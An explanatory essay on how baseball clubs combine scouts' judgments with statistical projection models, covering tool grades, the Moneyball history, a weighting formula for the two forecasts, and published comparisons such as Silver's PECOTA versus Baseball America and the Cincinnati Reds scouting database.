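# Scouts and analytics in professional sport: what two decades show about combining human and model judgment

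## What would it mean for scouts and models to do better together?

Professional sports clubs pay for what players will do in the future, so they have to forecast it. For most of the twentieth century they relied on scouts, whom they employed to watch players and judge how good they would become. Since about 2003 clubs have also used projection models, which apply statistics or machine learning to past records and measurements to forecast a player's performance. Some years after each forecast, the player's career shows how far off it was. Few other professions have had experts and steadily improving models work on the same cases for so long and been able to check both against the outcome.

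Scouts and models do better together if their combined forecasts are more accurate than those of either alone. Only the accuracy of forecasts bears directly on who judges players better. People in sport often cite staffing decisions or results on the field as evidence about human judgment, but these can have other causes. A club may dismiss half its scouts to save money, and a club with a large analytics department may win a title because its pitchers stayed healthy.

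Most of the evidence comes from baseball. Its statistics separate a player's performance from the team's more cleanly than statistics in most other sports do, and the dispute between scouts and statisticians began there.

### What scouts do

Amateur scouts judge players who are not yet professional, mostly in high schools and colleges. Since 1965 major-league clubs have acquired these players in the United States through an annual draft, in which they take turns choosing, so a scout who really wants a player has to persuade the club to pick him before a rival does. Sandoval (2011), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the profession, described the people involved. An area scout covers three or four states, or a smaller area where there are many good players, such as southern California. A regional cross-checker, a senior scout who gives a second opinion, goes to see the best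 players on the area scout's list, and a national cross-checker follows up on those. For the most expensive picks, the general manager, who runs the club's player decisions, may go too. Shortly before the draft they all meet to debate hundreds of players and rank them in one list, "the board". For players picked after the first few rounds, the area scout is often the only person in the organization who has filed a report.

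Pro scouts judge players at other professional clubs, usually with a trade in mind. Each major-league club has several minor-league teams where young players develop, and The Hardball Times' *The State of Scouting* (2018) put the usual staff at 8 to 12 pro scouts per club for roughly 6,000 minor leaguers. No scout can see them all, so some clubs give each scout three to five rival organizations to follow at every level. Others assign scouts by region or league, so that several scouts form a view of each player as he moves up.

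Scouts who follow one organization for years can notice early when its players change. The Hardball Times gave the example of Tzu-Wei Lin, a light-hitting infielder in Boston's system who changed his swing in 2017. A scout who knew the old swing could spot and assess the new one weeks before Lin had batted often enough for his statistics to show the difference.

Amateur and pro scouts also write different kinds of reports. Pro scouts report on everyone they see. As Grantland's *Baseball Scout School, Part 4* explained, most high school and college players will never be professionals, so amateur scouts save time by writing up only the players they like. Old amateur reports therefore contain little about the players scouts saw and passed over, which makes it harder to check how good the scouts' judgment was.

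Cross-checking is a limited check because two scouts who agree may both be wrong. An essay in Baseball Prospectus, a publication devoted to statistical analysis of baseball, compared it to what researchers call inter-rater reliability, which is whether two people who examine the same thing reach the same judgment.

### How tool grades work

Baseball scouts record much of what they see as tool grades, which each rate one skill on a scale from 20 to 80, where 50 is the major-league average. Hitters have five tools (hitting, power, running, fielding and throwing), while pitchers get a grade for each type of pitch and for command, the ability to put the ball where they want. Kiley McDaniel, who has worked for several clubs as a scout and executive, explained the conventions in *Scouting Explained*, written for the baseball statistics website FanGraphs. Some tools have agreed benchmarks. A fastball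 at 90 or 91 miles an hour gets a 50, and one at 97 gets an 80. Power worth 15 to 18 home runs a season gets a 50, and power worth 40 or more gets an 80. Fielding has no such benchmark, so its grade depends on how the scout judges a player's range, hands and instincts together. Scouts also report on makeup, which means a player's character, work habits and capacity to learn.

Each tool gets a present grade and a future grade. A high school player who hits far below professional standard today but should become an average major-league hitter gets a 20/50 for hitting. Scouts then give an overall grade, which is a judgment of the player's whole value, including the risk of failure, rather than an average of the tool grades. McDaniel offered a rough conversion from overall grades to wins above replacement (WAR), an estimate of how many more games a team wins in a season with the player than with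 an easily available substitute. A 50 is worth two wins, a 60 three, a 70 five and an 80 seven.

The steps in that conversion are uneven, which matters to anyone doing arithmetic with grades. McDaniel described ten points as one standard deviation, the usual statistical unit of spread, but allowed that not every tool follows the bell curve. The Baseball Prospectus essay was stricter and called the scale ordinal, meaning that a 60 is better than a 50, but not necessarily by the same amount as a 70 is better than a 60. The essay warned that averaging such numbers produces garbage. Clubs have averaged them anyway. Keith Law, who worked in the Toronto Blue Jays' front office in the early 2000s, told The Ringer (2019) that the club used to average the five tools into an overall grade, including running speed, even though its general manager did not care whether his players could run.

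The most useful distinctions also fall within a narrow range of grades. Anyone can recognize an 80, but Joe Bohringer, an amateur scout for the Seattle Mariners, told Baseball Prospectus that most players are graded between 40 and 60, and that scouts prove their worth by telling a 50 from a 55.

### What a projection model takes in and puts out

ZiPS, one of the older public models, is a fairly typical example. Its developer, Dan Szymborski, described how it works in FanGraphs' *The 2026 ZiPS Projections Are Almost Here!* (2025). The program first estimates how good a player is now, called his baseline, from several seasons of statistics. It gives recent seasons more weight and adjusts for the ballpark, the league and the quality of the opposition. It then searches about 185,000 earlier baselines for hitters, or 152,000 for pitchers, to find players who were similar at a similar age, and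 projects the player's future from how they went on to perform. For Cal Raleigh, a power-hitting catcher, the matches include Johnny Bench in the early 1970s.

Projection models also pull every player partway towards the average, a adjustment known as regression to the mean, because a very good or very bad record is partly luck. Baseball Prospectus (2012) gave a simplified example when explaining its model, PECOTA. For a hitter with three full major-league seasons, one common set of weights draws 56% of the forecast from his own record and 44% from the league average. The split varies with the model and with how much the player has played. FanGraphs' *OOPSY 2026 Top 100 Prospects*, a ranking from a newer model, lists the share of each hitter's projection that comes from his actual performance. It was 80% for Samuel Basallo, a 21-year-old who had already reached the majors, and 12% for Eli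 Willits, an 18-year-old shortstop who had barely begun to play in the low minors. Willits's projection is based mostly on how players in general turn out, so a scout who has watched him closely could add a lot to it.

A projection system produces a range of outcomes for each player, though people tend to read only the middle of it. Before the 2025 season, ZiPS gave just one player a projected batting average of .300, a traditional mark of a fine hitter. But adding up every player's chances of passing that mark gave an expected total of about 15 hitters, and 13 passed it.

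Projection models now use more kinds of data. ZiPS has made more use of pitch velocity since 2013 and, more recently, of tracking data (radar and camera measurements of the ball and players, such as pitch speed and spin). OOPSY now includes bat speed. Much of the information that scouts used to collect with radar guns now goes directly into the models.

Other relevant facts are missing from the model's data. Szymborski's examples were a pitcher whose club had forbidden him to throw his slider while he recovered from an injury, and an outfielder who had a death or other tragedy in the family in July. He refuses to adjust for such things by hand, even when doing so would improve a particular projection, because he thinks users should know they are getting only data. That is a good rule for anyone who plans to combine the projection with human judgment, because the projection doesn't already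 include someone's undisclosed opinion. Statistics also get less reliable the further a player is from the majors, as Bohringer pointed out, so the model is weakest on the teenagers amateur scouts spend much of their time on.

### *Moneyball* as an event and as a forecast

Michael Lewis's *Moneyball* (2003) describes how Billy Beane, general manager of the Oakland Athletics, built winning teams with little money. In 2002 Oakland ranked twelfth in the American League in payroll and first in wins, according to *Who's On First*, a review of the book in The New Republic by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Beane thought other clubs overpaid for athletic looks and stolen bases and underpaid for hitters who drew walks. His assistant Paul DePodesta used a computer to project players from their statistics, without having seen them swing a bat. Beane imposed this approach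 on his scouts in the 2002 draft. According to extracts in SuperSummary's study guide to *Moneyball*, Oakland got 13 of the 20 players on its wish list, when most clubs would have been happy with three, and took players its own scouts had dismissed as too short, too fat or too slow. Thaler and Sunstein concluded, "Statistical methods outperform experts. It's not even close." That went further than their evidence. Wins per dollar show that a club spent well, but not how accurately anyone forecast a given player or what a scout and a computer might have achieved together.

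In Lewis's book, Beane toys with the idea of firing all the scouts and drafting from DePodesta's laptop. A year later, in *Out Of Their Tree*, his *Sports Illustrated* reply to the book's critics, Lewis (2004) praised Toronto's new general manager, J.P. Ricciardi, who had dismissed many of the club's scouts, brought in a statistical analyst and begun to look for bargains in trades. Lewis predicted that "every enlightened G.M. on a budget" would end up doing the same. Toronto had cut its payroll from $82 million to $53 million and won more games. The words "on a budget" are missing from the paperback postscript, as The Ringer quoted it, so that version covers all clubs and not only poor ones. As a prediction about jobs, it was wrong for a long time, since the average club employed more scouts in 2019 than it had a decade earlier. The prediction rested on the claim that once a club has a good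 model, its scouts add too little accuracy to be worth their salaries.

### Complementarity, and the weaker claim that resembles it

Complementarity means that people and a model together do better than either the people or the model alone.

Suppose that scouts working alone miss a player's future value by an average of 1.5 wins a season, and a model alone misses by 1.0. Suppose also that when the scouts see the model's forecast before writing their own, their average miss falls to 1.1. A company selling the model could truthfully advertise that it cuts scouts' errors by more than a quarter, but the club would still forecast better by using the model alone. The model helps the scouts in this example, but the two are not complementary. A study would miss this if it compared scouts with and without the model but never tested the model alone.

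For a 16-year-old who has never played an official game, there may be no statistics worth modelling, and the scout's forecast is then the standard that the scout and model together have to beat. That standard changes as models improve and data cover younger players, so a pairing that was complementary in 2005 may not be today.

A fair test also needs both sides to forecast the same thing at the same time, and in practice they often don't. The OOPSY model's list ranks prospects by their projected best season. The prospect writers at FanGraphs, who combine scouting with other information, grade players by their average value over their first six major-league years. Some of the disagreement between the two lists may come from this difference. About 60% of the names on the OOPSY list also made the writers' top 100, including 23 of the model's first 25, so most of the disagreement is further down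 the list. Combining the forecasts can help only if they differ, but the differences don't show which forecast is right.

People inside the game tend to assume that scouts and models add to each other. The developer of OOPSY called projections a "useful complement" to scouting, not a substitute for it. Sig Mejdal, who helped run analytics for the St. Louis Cardinals and the Houston Astros before joining Baltimore, went further, telling The Ringer that scouts add "tremendous predictive ability" after a club has learned what it can from the numbers. This is a direct claim of complementarity from someone with access to years of internal reports and strong professional reasons to prefer the numbers. But Mejdal gave no figures to support it, so it counts only as informed testimony.

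### Three ways to join them

A club can use a fixed formula to combine scouts' grades with other data, a method called mechanical combination. The projection system OOPSY does this for fielding, because no public tracking data exist for fielders in the minor leagues. Each extra ten points of fielding grade adds five runs per full season to a player's projected defence. Once the player has 250 innings in the majors, the formula uses tracking data instead. Adding the grades moved Jesús Made, a 19-year-old shortstop, up to twelfth among the model's hitters, from outside the top 30 the previous September.

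Clubs do the same with more care. Some scouts use the whole scale and others stay close to 50, so a cautious scout's 55 may mean the same as a bolder colleague's 60. Mejdal described correcting for this by adjusting every scout's grades to make them comparable before they enter the projection. A formula cannot use anything the form has no box for. When Baseball America, a magazine that covers the sport's prospects, surveyed 27 scouts anonymously in the winter of 2024–25, one complained that the club wanted "the grades for the model, not the words". Another said that his reports affected the model in only three areas.

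A club can instead let a person decide after seeing the model's recommendation. In this approach, called holistic combination, the person weighs all the information in their head and gives one verdict. A verdict that departs from the model's recommendation is an override. One scout in the survey described a club where people discuss a player's makeup and aptitude and may then adjust the model's result for reasons the model cannot calculate. Another club drafts players in the model's order. Holistic combination can take in any information, including the slider that the pitcher was not allowed to throw, but the person has to guess how much weight each piece of information deserves.

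A less obvious problem is that a scout who has already seen the data may just restate them as a grade. Law recalled the curveball of Carter Stewart, a high draft pick in 2018, which had one of the highest spin rates on record for an amateur. He said nobody hesitated to grade it 70, because the data supported that grade and no one would question it. The grade may well have been right, but a club that adds it to the spin rate is counting some of the same evidence twice.

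The last possibility is to divide the tasks, using scouts where the model is weak and relying on the model elsewhere. A scout in the Baseball America survey said that his club wants scouts' opinions on high school players and on questions the model can't answer. The San Diego Padres sent several scouts to watch Fernando Tatis Jr. before he had played an official minor-league game, when there was no record to model, and traded for him. The Astros had tracking equipment in most of the parks that mattered, so they encouraged their scouts to leave the radar gun at home and focus on what the equipment missed. Dividing the tasks this way means that clubs don't have to average two opinions of the same player. The gain depends on choosing the right division and changing it when the data improve.

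Real clubs mix all of these. A scout's fielding grade may go into the formula in March, and the same scout may argue against the formula's ranking in June.

### How much should the scout count?

A standard formula gives the best weighted average of a scout's and a model's forecasts for the same player. Both forecasts must first be in the same unit, such as wins per season, which means converting the scout's grades by checking how past players with those grades went on to perform. If both forecasts are unbiased, meaning their errors average out to zero, the best weights depend on three numbers. Two are the standard deviations of the model's errors, *m*, and the scout's errors, *s*, which measure the typical size of those errors. The third is *r*, the correlation between the model's errors and the scout's. It is 1 if the errors are always in the same direction and proportion, and 0 if one forecaster's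 errors don't help predict the other's.

If the scout gets a weight *w* and the model gets the rest, the squared error of the average is, over many players,

w²·s² + (1 − w)²·m² + 2·w·(1 − w)·r·m·s

and the weight that makes this as small as possible is

**w = (m² − r·m·s) / (m² + s² − 2·r·m·s)**

The bottom of the fraction is positive in any realistic case, so the scout's weight is positive only if the top is, which requires *r* to be smaller than *m/s*. If the scout's errors are one and a half times as large as the model's, *m/s* is two thirds. The scout then gets some weight if the correlation is below two thirds and none if it is exactly two thirds. Above that, the formula gives a negative weight, which in practice means leaving the scout out.

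A scout can meet this condition even if much less accurate than the model, as long as the scout is wrong about different players or in different directions. If the model rates a player too high and the scout rates him too low, averaging the two ratings cancels some of the error. If both rate him too high for the same reason, perhaps because both trusted the same inflated college statistics, the average will be too high as well.

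A club that hires scouts on accuracy alone can pick the wrong one, because a less accurate scout may improve the model's predictions more if their errors are unrelated. Suppose the model's error is 1.0. One hypothetical scout has an error of 1.2 but reads the same statistics as the model and makes similar mistakes, with a correlation of 0.8. The best combination gives this scout a weight of 8% and has an error of 0.998, a negligible improvement. A second scout has an error of 2.0, but this scout's mistakes are uncorrelated with the model's. The best combination gives the second scout a weight of 20% and reduces the error to 0.89.

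Shared errors reduce the scout's best weight only when somebody could have avoided them. If a pitcher tears a ligament that nobody could have known about, both forecasts miss by the same amount. Such bad luck raises the correlation, but it also raises *m* and *s*, and the effects cancel out in the formula, so the best weight doesn't change. It does increase the total error, which makes a real gain from combining the forecasts look smaller and harder to detect.

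The next example has a more ordinary scout, with an error of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.3, and a model that improves while the scout stays the same.

| Model's error alone | Best weight on the scout | Error at the best weight | Error at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 23% | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| 0.7 | 8% | 0.69 | 0.92 |

With the weaker model, the best weight for the scout's judgment is just under a quarter, and the combination is about 7% more accurate than the model alone. This complementarity appears only when the weight is roughly right. Weighting the two equally gives 1.02, slightly worse than not consulting the scout at all, though equal weights feel fair and a group might well drift into using them.

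With the better model, adding the scout's judgment only reduces the error from 0.70 to 0.69. Equal weighting is now a serious mistake that raises the error by almost a third. There is also less room to get the weight wrong. A little algebra shows that the combination beats the model alone as long as the scout's weight is less than twice its best value, a limit of about 47% in the first row and 17% in the second. So a habit of deferring to an experienced scout that did little harm when the model was crude can do serious harm once the model improves, even if the scout is as good as before.

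Even this may overstate the scout's value, because the example holds the correlation at 0.3 while the model improves. If the model improves by including measurements of what scouts used to see, such as velocity and spin, it now contains some of what only the scout knew, and the best weight for the scout falls further than the table suggests. If it improves in another way, such as through better ageing curves, the scout still has that separate knowledge.

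These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any club's records. Real weights have to be estimated from past cases, which is hard to do well. In 2012, Baseball Prospectus tried to solve a simpler problem, how much each of a hitter's last three seasons should count in the next forecast. An ordinary regression gave the latest season more than two and a half times the weight of the oldest. A version that accounted for how often the hitter had batted in each season fitted the data better and gave the three almost equal weights of 1, 0.92 and 0.90. To test the two methods, the analysts simulated players whose talent never changed, so the correct weights were equal. The ordinary regression still gave the older seasons less weight, 0.8 and 0.3, an error the analysts could detect only because they already knew the correct answer.

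It is harder to decide how much weight to give a scout's reports than a season of a player's statistics. McDaniel told The Ringer that the scouts his clubs most needed to assess covered the lowest levels of the minors, where it takes at least four or five years to learn whether a report was right. By then, he said, the scout has had four new contracts, has been either promoted or fired, and has probably changed as a judge of players.

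## Did scouts plus statistics predict baseball careers better than either alone?

A complete test would take the same players at the same age and compare three forecasts with their careers: one from scouts who had seen no statistics, one from a model that used no scouting, and one that combined the two. The published tests mostly leave out at least one of these forecasts. They give good evidence that scouting and statistics each help predict a player's career, but much weaker evidence on how much either adds to the other.

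### PECOTA against Baseball America

In 2006 Nate Silver, who created PECOTA, began ranking prospects using only the model. For each player, the program found the 20 most similar players in its records and scored him by how well they had performed in their best five-year stretch. Introducing the 2007 list in Baseball Prospectus, Silver wrote that he did not expect it to be as accurate as rankings by people who watched the players, such as those from Baseball America and Kevin Goldstein, the site's own prospect writer.

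In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Silver compared two 2006 lists of the top 100 prospects by what the players had done in the major leagues by the end of 2011. The players on Baseball America's list, which was made by people, had been worth 630 wins to their clubs. That was about 15% more than the 546 wins from the players chosen by PECOTA, a statistical system.

Baseball America's writers had access to both scouting information and players' statistics, while the model had only statistics. The writers' better predictions therefore support the claim that scouts and statistics together beat statistics alone. The result doesn't show whether the statistics helped the scouts, because nobody drew up a list from scouting alone.

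The result also comes from a single year's lists, and a few players account for much of the value on any such list. In 2014, Baseball Prospectus reviewed ten players whom PECOTA had ranked in its top 25 for 2006 but Baseball America had left out of its top 50. Over the next seven years or so, the ten were worth about 80 wins in total. Four of them, Dustin Pedroia, Ian Kinsler, Adam Jones and Corey Hart, produced nearly all of that. A similar group of nine from the 2007 list was worth about 48 wins, of which Pedroia, who was in both groups, produced 19.5.

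Still, an average of eight wins is respectable for players the scouts doubted. Baseball America's whole hundred averaged 6.3 by Silver's count, though over one season fewer and possibly on a different measure of wins. The comparison is tilted towards PECOTA, because the ten players came from near the top of its list. But it is a decent hint that adding the model would have improved a scouting list, which Silver's totals can't show.

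Individual misses show what each side lacked. Yusmeiro Petit struck out 29% of the batters he faced in Double-A, the second-highest level of the minors, when he was 20, and PECOTA ranked him 17th. The model's data didn't show that he relied on command and deception rather than a fast pitch. Baseball America's writers knew this and ranked him much lower, and he ended up being worth slightly less than zero wins. Scouts underrated Chris Iannetta, a catcher, because they marked him down for his arm and athleticism. PECOTA ranked him tenth in 2007 because he hit for power and got on base, and he was worth 12 wins.

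The same 2014 article compared a new PECOTA top 100 with the top 101 of Jason Parks, then the site's prospect writer. Only 34 players appeared on both lists, and each list included future stars that the other missed. PECOTA ranked Mookie Betts 53rd and José Ramírez 96th, but neither made Parks's list. Parks ranked Francisco Lindor sixth and Kris Bryant 17th, while PECOTA ranked them 170th and 816th.

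Baseball Prospectus also merged the two lists with a fixed formula, the square root of the product of a player's two ranks. Anyone missing from Parks's list or below 150th on PECOTA's counted as 150th on that list. The merged top 60 included Lindor and Bryant but not Betts or Ramírez, because a player missing from Parks's list had to be in PECOTA's top 30 to get in.

The formula had another fault. Bryant had joined the Chicago Cubs the summer before and had played few professional games, so his 816th place reflected missing data more than a low opinion. The formula treated it as a low opinion anyway and moved him down to 29th. (Not that the scouts were always right about players with no record. Mark Appel, a pitcher in the same position, was 21st for Parks and 1,918th for PECOTA, and he barely pitched in the majors.)

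### KATOH with and without the scouts

The cleanest public test comes from Chris Mitchell's KATOH, a projection system for minor leaguers. In 2016, *An Improved KATOH Top-100 List*, published on FanGraphs, presented two versions side by side. KATOH used minor-league performance, age, level and position to project a player's WAR over his first six major-league seasons. KATOH+ also used the player's place on Baseball America's top 100. Because the versions differed only in their use of that ranking, comparing them directly tests scouts and statistics, combined by a formula, against statistics alone.

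Mitchell reported that the ranking improved the projections, but he did not say by how much, or whether the improvement held for players outside the data used to fit the model. Testing on other players matters because adding a variable nearly always improves a model's fit to old data. He also worried that Baseball America's 1991 and 2016 lists were made by different people with different information. A formula fitted to the old rankings may give the new ones the wrong weight.

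Adding the scouts' ranking changed some players' projections a lot. Yoan Moncada went from 7.1 projected wins to 13.0, and Dylan Cozens, second on the statistics-only list, fell from 14.1 to 8.4. Cozens hardly played in the majors, so the scouts were right to doubt him. But their ranking also moved Rhys Hoskins down from 26th to 78th, and he became Philadelphia's regular first baseman. Neither list ranked Aaron Judge highly. He was 70th without the scouts and 51st with them, and he became one of the best hitters in the game. Drawing a broader conclusion would require scoring both lists in full.

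FanGraphs' *The 2016 All-KATOH Team* also supported the use of scouts. It reported that players with good minor-league statistics whom prospect writers had overlooked tended to do worse than those statistics suggested, often because they had weak physical tools. If that holds generally, a player's absence from the scouts' lists is useful information. In the article's examples, KATOH would have been badly wrong about Ruben Quevedo and Joe Thurston, but it would have identified Robinson Canó, Josh Donaldson and Dan Haren early.

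Mitchell deliberately kept the less accurate version. He used KATOH to find players the industry was rating wrongly, and a model that already includes the industry's opinion is poor at that. In terms of the weighting formula, adding the rankings makes the model's errors more like the scouts'. The developer of OOPSY took the opposite view in 2026. When scouts' fielding grades brought that model closer to "industry wisdom", he wrote in FanGraphs that he liked to see that sort of change. That is reasonable for a model used alone, but a club that wants a second opinion on its scouts would do better with Mitchell's approach.

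### What grades and written reports predict

FanGraphs' writers give each prospect an overall grade as well as a ranking. For *How Do Prospect Grades Translate to Future Outcomes?* (2025), Ben Clemens took every player the site had graded 45 or better from 2019 to 2022 and looked up their projected WAR three years later. He counted players projected below half a win a season as washed out and those projected at 2.5 wins or more as above average or stars.

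| Grade | Hitters | Washed out | Above average or star | Pitchers | Washed out | Above average or star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 295 | 51% | 7% | 230 | 53% | 5% |
| 50 | 197 | 23% | 23% | 96 | 27% | 22% |
| 55 | 54 | 17% | 37% | 30 | 17% | 27% |
| 60 | 42 | 14% | 55% | 12 | 17% | 25% |

Among hitters, each step up in grade brought more good players and fewer failures. Pitchers graded 60 did no better than those graded 55, though there were only 12 of them. Clemens compared the grades with later projections instead of results so that an injury or a blocked path to the majors would not count against a grade, but this means the test checks one forecast against another. The test also did not compare the grades with a statistics-only model, which might have sorted the same hitters just as well.

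The written part of a scouting report may contain information that the grades leave out. Danovitch (2019), in *Trouble with the Curve*, collected almost 10,000 public reports on prospects from MLB.com and FanGraphs and trained two programs to predict from the words alone whether a player would reach the majors. One program used word frequencies, and the other used RoBERTa, an early language model. Danovitch hid players' names and all numbers so that the programs could not use a player's identity or the size of his signing bonus.

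The word-frequency program was right 82% of the time and RoBERTa 81%, but a program that always answered no would have been right 80% of the time, because 80% of the players never made it. A fairer measure averages a program's accuracy on players who made it with its accuracy on those who didn't, which gives the always-no program 50%. On that measure, the word-frequency program scored 66% and RoBERTa 69%, so the words have real but modest predictive value.

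Danovitch took this as an endorsement of the scout's role, but it is a weak one because the study never tried a statistical model on the same players. The reports also describe how players have been performing. Even with the numbers hidden, a sentence about a hitter who struggled early and then rebounded gives the program information about his statistics, so part of what it learned from the reports may not be the scouts' judgment.

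FanGraphs' later *Enhancing Prospect Outlooks Using Scouting Report Text* tested whether the text of scouting reports improves predictions based on scouts' grades. It covered 2,615 players from MLB.com's team lists for 2014 to 2020, of whom 851 had played in the majors by the end of 2020. A model with grades, age and position classified 83.9% of the held-out players correctly. Adding the text raised that to 86.0%, a gain of 11 players out of about 520. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so luck could account for a good part of the difference.

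A more awkward problem is that some of the text may describe the event the model was supposed to predict. Players can stay on prospect lists after a short spell in the majors, and the test pooled each player's reports from every year he was listed. Both versions of the model also included scouts' grades, and neither included a proper statistical projection, so the test only compares some scouting information with more of it.

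Language models have improved enormously since Danovitch's study, but some recent baseball research has used them to predict pitches. *Neural Sabermetrics with World Model* (2026) trained one on more than seven million pitch sequences. It correctly predicted about 64% of next pitches and 78% of batters' decisions to swing, which could help during a game but not in forecasting a teenager's career. Testing a current model on old scouting reports would require removing much more than the players' names. A model trained on most of the internet could probably identify a famous player from his position, home state and draft year, and its training data would already include how his career went.

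### The Cincinnati Reds' reports

Public prospect writers are not club scouts, and clubs keep their scouts' reports private. The main exception is a Cincinnati Reds database of more than 73,000 reports from 1991 to 2003, which a former member of the front office gave to The Ringer. Danovitch, summarizing The Ringer's analysis, reported that the scouts' numerical grades correlated moderately with how well players performed and how long they lasted. The Reds' scouts had radar guns but not the automatic systems that now track pitches and batted balls in minor-league parks, so their reports come closer to scouting alone than any modern prospect list.

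The collection contains many serious mistakes. Travis Hafner was among the best hitters in baseball from 2004 to 2006, but scouts had advised against acquiring him in ten of the Reds' eleven reports on him. One called him a "ball tops guy", meaning he would get no further than the low minors. Ben Davis, a catcher with what more than one scout called a "Gods body", got 18 reports without a rejection but hardly hit in the majors. In June 2000 a scout watched Albert Pujols, complained that he didn't hustle, and saw him as a regular on a mediocre team.

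These stories make the scouts look worse than they were. The Ringer (2019) listed 25 players who became very valuable after at least one Reds scout had rejected them. Only three of them (Hafner, David Ross and Chone Figgins) were rejected in most of their reports. Pujols was rejected in one of seven. The list also leaves out the thousands of minor leaguers whom scouts rejected and who then failed. Most minor leaguers never establish themselves in the majors, so a scout who rejected everybody would have been right most of the time.

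The faults that affected the whole database matter more. Scouts played safe by grading most players near the middle of the scale, which made it hard to tell players apart. Hank Sargent, a cross-checker for the Reds, described ending up with "47 52s and 58 53s" if people didn't use the full scale. Some scouts habitually graded too high and others too low. Overall ratings combined the separate tools using weights that nobody had thought through, much like Toronto's simple average of all five.

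The forms left out some useful questions. None of the scouts who wrote about Hafner mentioned his patience at the plate, and when Keith Law worked for Toronto, he had to push to get plate discipline onto the club's reports. He thought scouts might not consider it unless someone asked. Statistics could have filled some of these gaps. In 1985, before the database begins, the Texas Rangers drafted Bobby Witt, an extremely hard-throwing pitcher, with the third pick. Law looked up Witt's college record years later and told The Ringer that the numbers were "comically bad" because Witt couldn't throw strikes. Witt walked five batters per nine innings in the majors.

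In other cases, the statistics of the time would not have helped. Ross, a catcher, was exceptionally good at framing, or receiving a pitch so that the umpire is more likely to call it a strike. One Reds scout wrote that he "Frames ok". Later pitch-tracking data ranked Ross fourth in framing among 120 catchers from 2008 to 2018, but nobody could measure framing when the Reds' scouts saw him. A model built in 2001 would have underrated him too, so combining it with the scouts' judgment would not have cancelled the error.

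Sargent's reports were much better than his colleagues'. In two years he filed almost 400 on amateurs and more than 1,250 on professionals, and The Ringer found that they correlated unusually well with players' careers. His grades were also up to 50% more spread out. Before the 1998 draft he gave Adam Dunn, a future star hitter, an overall 60.7, while the five other Reds scouts averaged 52.2. Sargent credited a system he had learned in Montreal, which set out the tools that matter at each position. For example, speed hardly matters for a catcher, nor does arm strength for a first baseman.

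### How grades became model inputs

Sig Mejdal's groups at St. Louis and later Houston tried to correct scouts' grades after the scouts had filed them. Mejdal called this a "straightforward exercise", which it was by then because the reports were on a computer. Law said it would have been unthinkable in Toronto a few years earlier. The Reds' scouts were still writing some reports by hand in 1997.

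The exercise starts by putting every scout's grades on a common scale. Mejdal has not published his formula, but the standard method is to subtract a scout's average grade from each grade and divide by the standard deviation of that scout's grades. The result measures how unusual the grade is for that scout. Multiplying it by the standard deviation of the whole department's grades and adding the department's average converts it back to the usual grading scale.

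Suppose the department's grades average 48 with a standard deviation of 6. Two scouts also average 48, but the cautious one has a standard deviation of 4 and the bold one has a standard deviation of 8. A 55 from the cautious scout is 1.75 standard deviations above his average, so it becomes 58.5 on the department's scale. A 60 from the bold scout is 1.5 standard deviations above his average, so it becomes 57. The correction ranks the cautious scout's player higher, even though his original grade was lower.

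The corrected number goes only into the projection, so a scout who looks up his own report still sees the 55 he gave. Some clubs don't correct scouts' numbers and prefer to keep telling them to use the whole scale.

They have a point, because the correction can't restore distinctions that a scout never made. If he gave 47 players a 52, the formula gives all 47 the same number. A scout's high average can also reflect good players rather than generous grading. A scout who covers southern California will probably see better players than one who covers the Dakotas, and subtracting each scout's average would remove that real difference. A careful analyst would compare scouts on players whom several of them had seen, as six Reds scouts had seen Dunn.

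The next step is to find out what the corrected grades predict. Analysts usually take players from past years whose careers have gone far enough to judge, and check whether those with higher grades beat the statistical forecasts made at the time. If they did, the size of the difference determines how much weight to give the grade. If they only matched their forecasts, the scouts were right about the players but gave the club no information beyond the statistics.

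Scouts and statistics complement each other only if the two together predict careers better than either alone. Mejdal had this test in mind when he said that scouts add a lot after a club has learned what it can from the statistics. The test can also be run separately on each tool that scouts grade, such as running speed. Mejdal said that the Cardinals and Astros paid little attention to the scouts' overall grade, which fits with an approach where a club uses data to decide how much running speed is worth.

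Mejdal's groups were not good at rating individual scouts in fine detail. Knowing that one scout is excellent on curveballs and poor on catchers would help, but few scouts file enough reports of each kind, and the outcomes take years to arrive. Mejdal thought clubs mostly made these judgments by intuition.

### What distorts the tests

All of these tests judge forecasts by players' careers, which clubs partly control. Chandler and Stevens, in *An Exploratory Study of Minor League Baseball Statistics*, followed 1,019 hitters drafted from 1999 to 2002 and used each player's draft position to measure what clubs had thought of him beforehand. That early opinion kept influencing which players clubs promoted. Clubs seemed to go by performance alone only for players picked around the 18th round. Texas had taken Hafner in the 31st round, and he didn't reach the majors until he was 25, although he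 had hit superbly at every level below.

So a scout's high grade can be partly self-fulfilling. This matters most when the outcome studied is reaching the majors, as in Danovitch's study and the FanGraphs test of report text, because a club can promote a favourite who doesn't deserve it. It matters less when the outcome is wins, because a poor player who gets a long trial adds little to his total and may reduce it. Silver's comparison, which uses wins, is therefore less affected by this problem than the tests of written reports, although a good player who never gets a chance counts as a failure in both.

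Some players never enter the data, such as those whom amateur scouts saw but didn't write up. The Reds' professional files are better on this point because they include rejected players. Public lists have the same gap as amateur reports, and it can produce odd results. Danovitch found that reports mentioning elbow surgery were more likely to belong to players who made the majors, even though surgery is presumably bad for a pitcher's prospects. Danovitch suggested that writers lose interest in players who don't come back from it.

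Scouting and statistical rankings have also become harder to tell apart. FanGraphs' *2026 Top 100 Prospects* bases its summaries on available data as well as its writers' own observations. According to *Get Ready For James Wood's MLB Debut*, Baseball America found new names for its June 2024 list by talking to scouts, attending games and analyzing tracking data. OOPSY, in turn, takes fielding grades from FanGraphs' scouting writers. In 2014 PECOTA and Parks agreed on about a third of their names, and in 2026 OOPSY and the FanGraphs writers agreed on about 60%. These are different systems and different writers, so the rise proves little, but it is what one would expect if each side were borrowing from the other. Anyone who repeated Silver's comparison today would be comparing two rankings that each combine scouting and statistics.

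Scouts and models still disagree in useful ways, and some of their disagreements are recorded before the outcome is known. In April 2025 Eric Longenhagen, the lead prospect analyst at FanGraphs, wrote that he rated the infielder Aron Estrada a good deal lower than a model probably would. OOPSY later ranked Estrada 31st for 2026, while the FanGraphs writers left him out of their top 100. A few hundred cases like this, scored in the early 2030s, would be more informative than any of the tests above.

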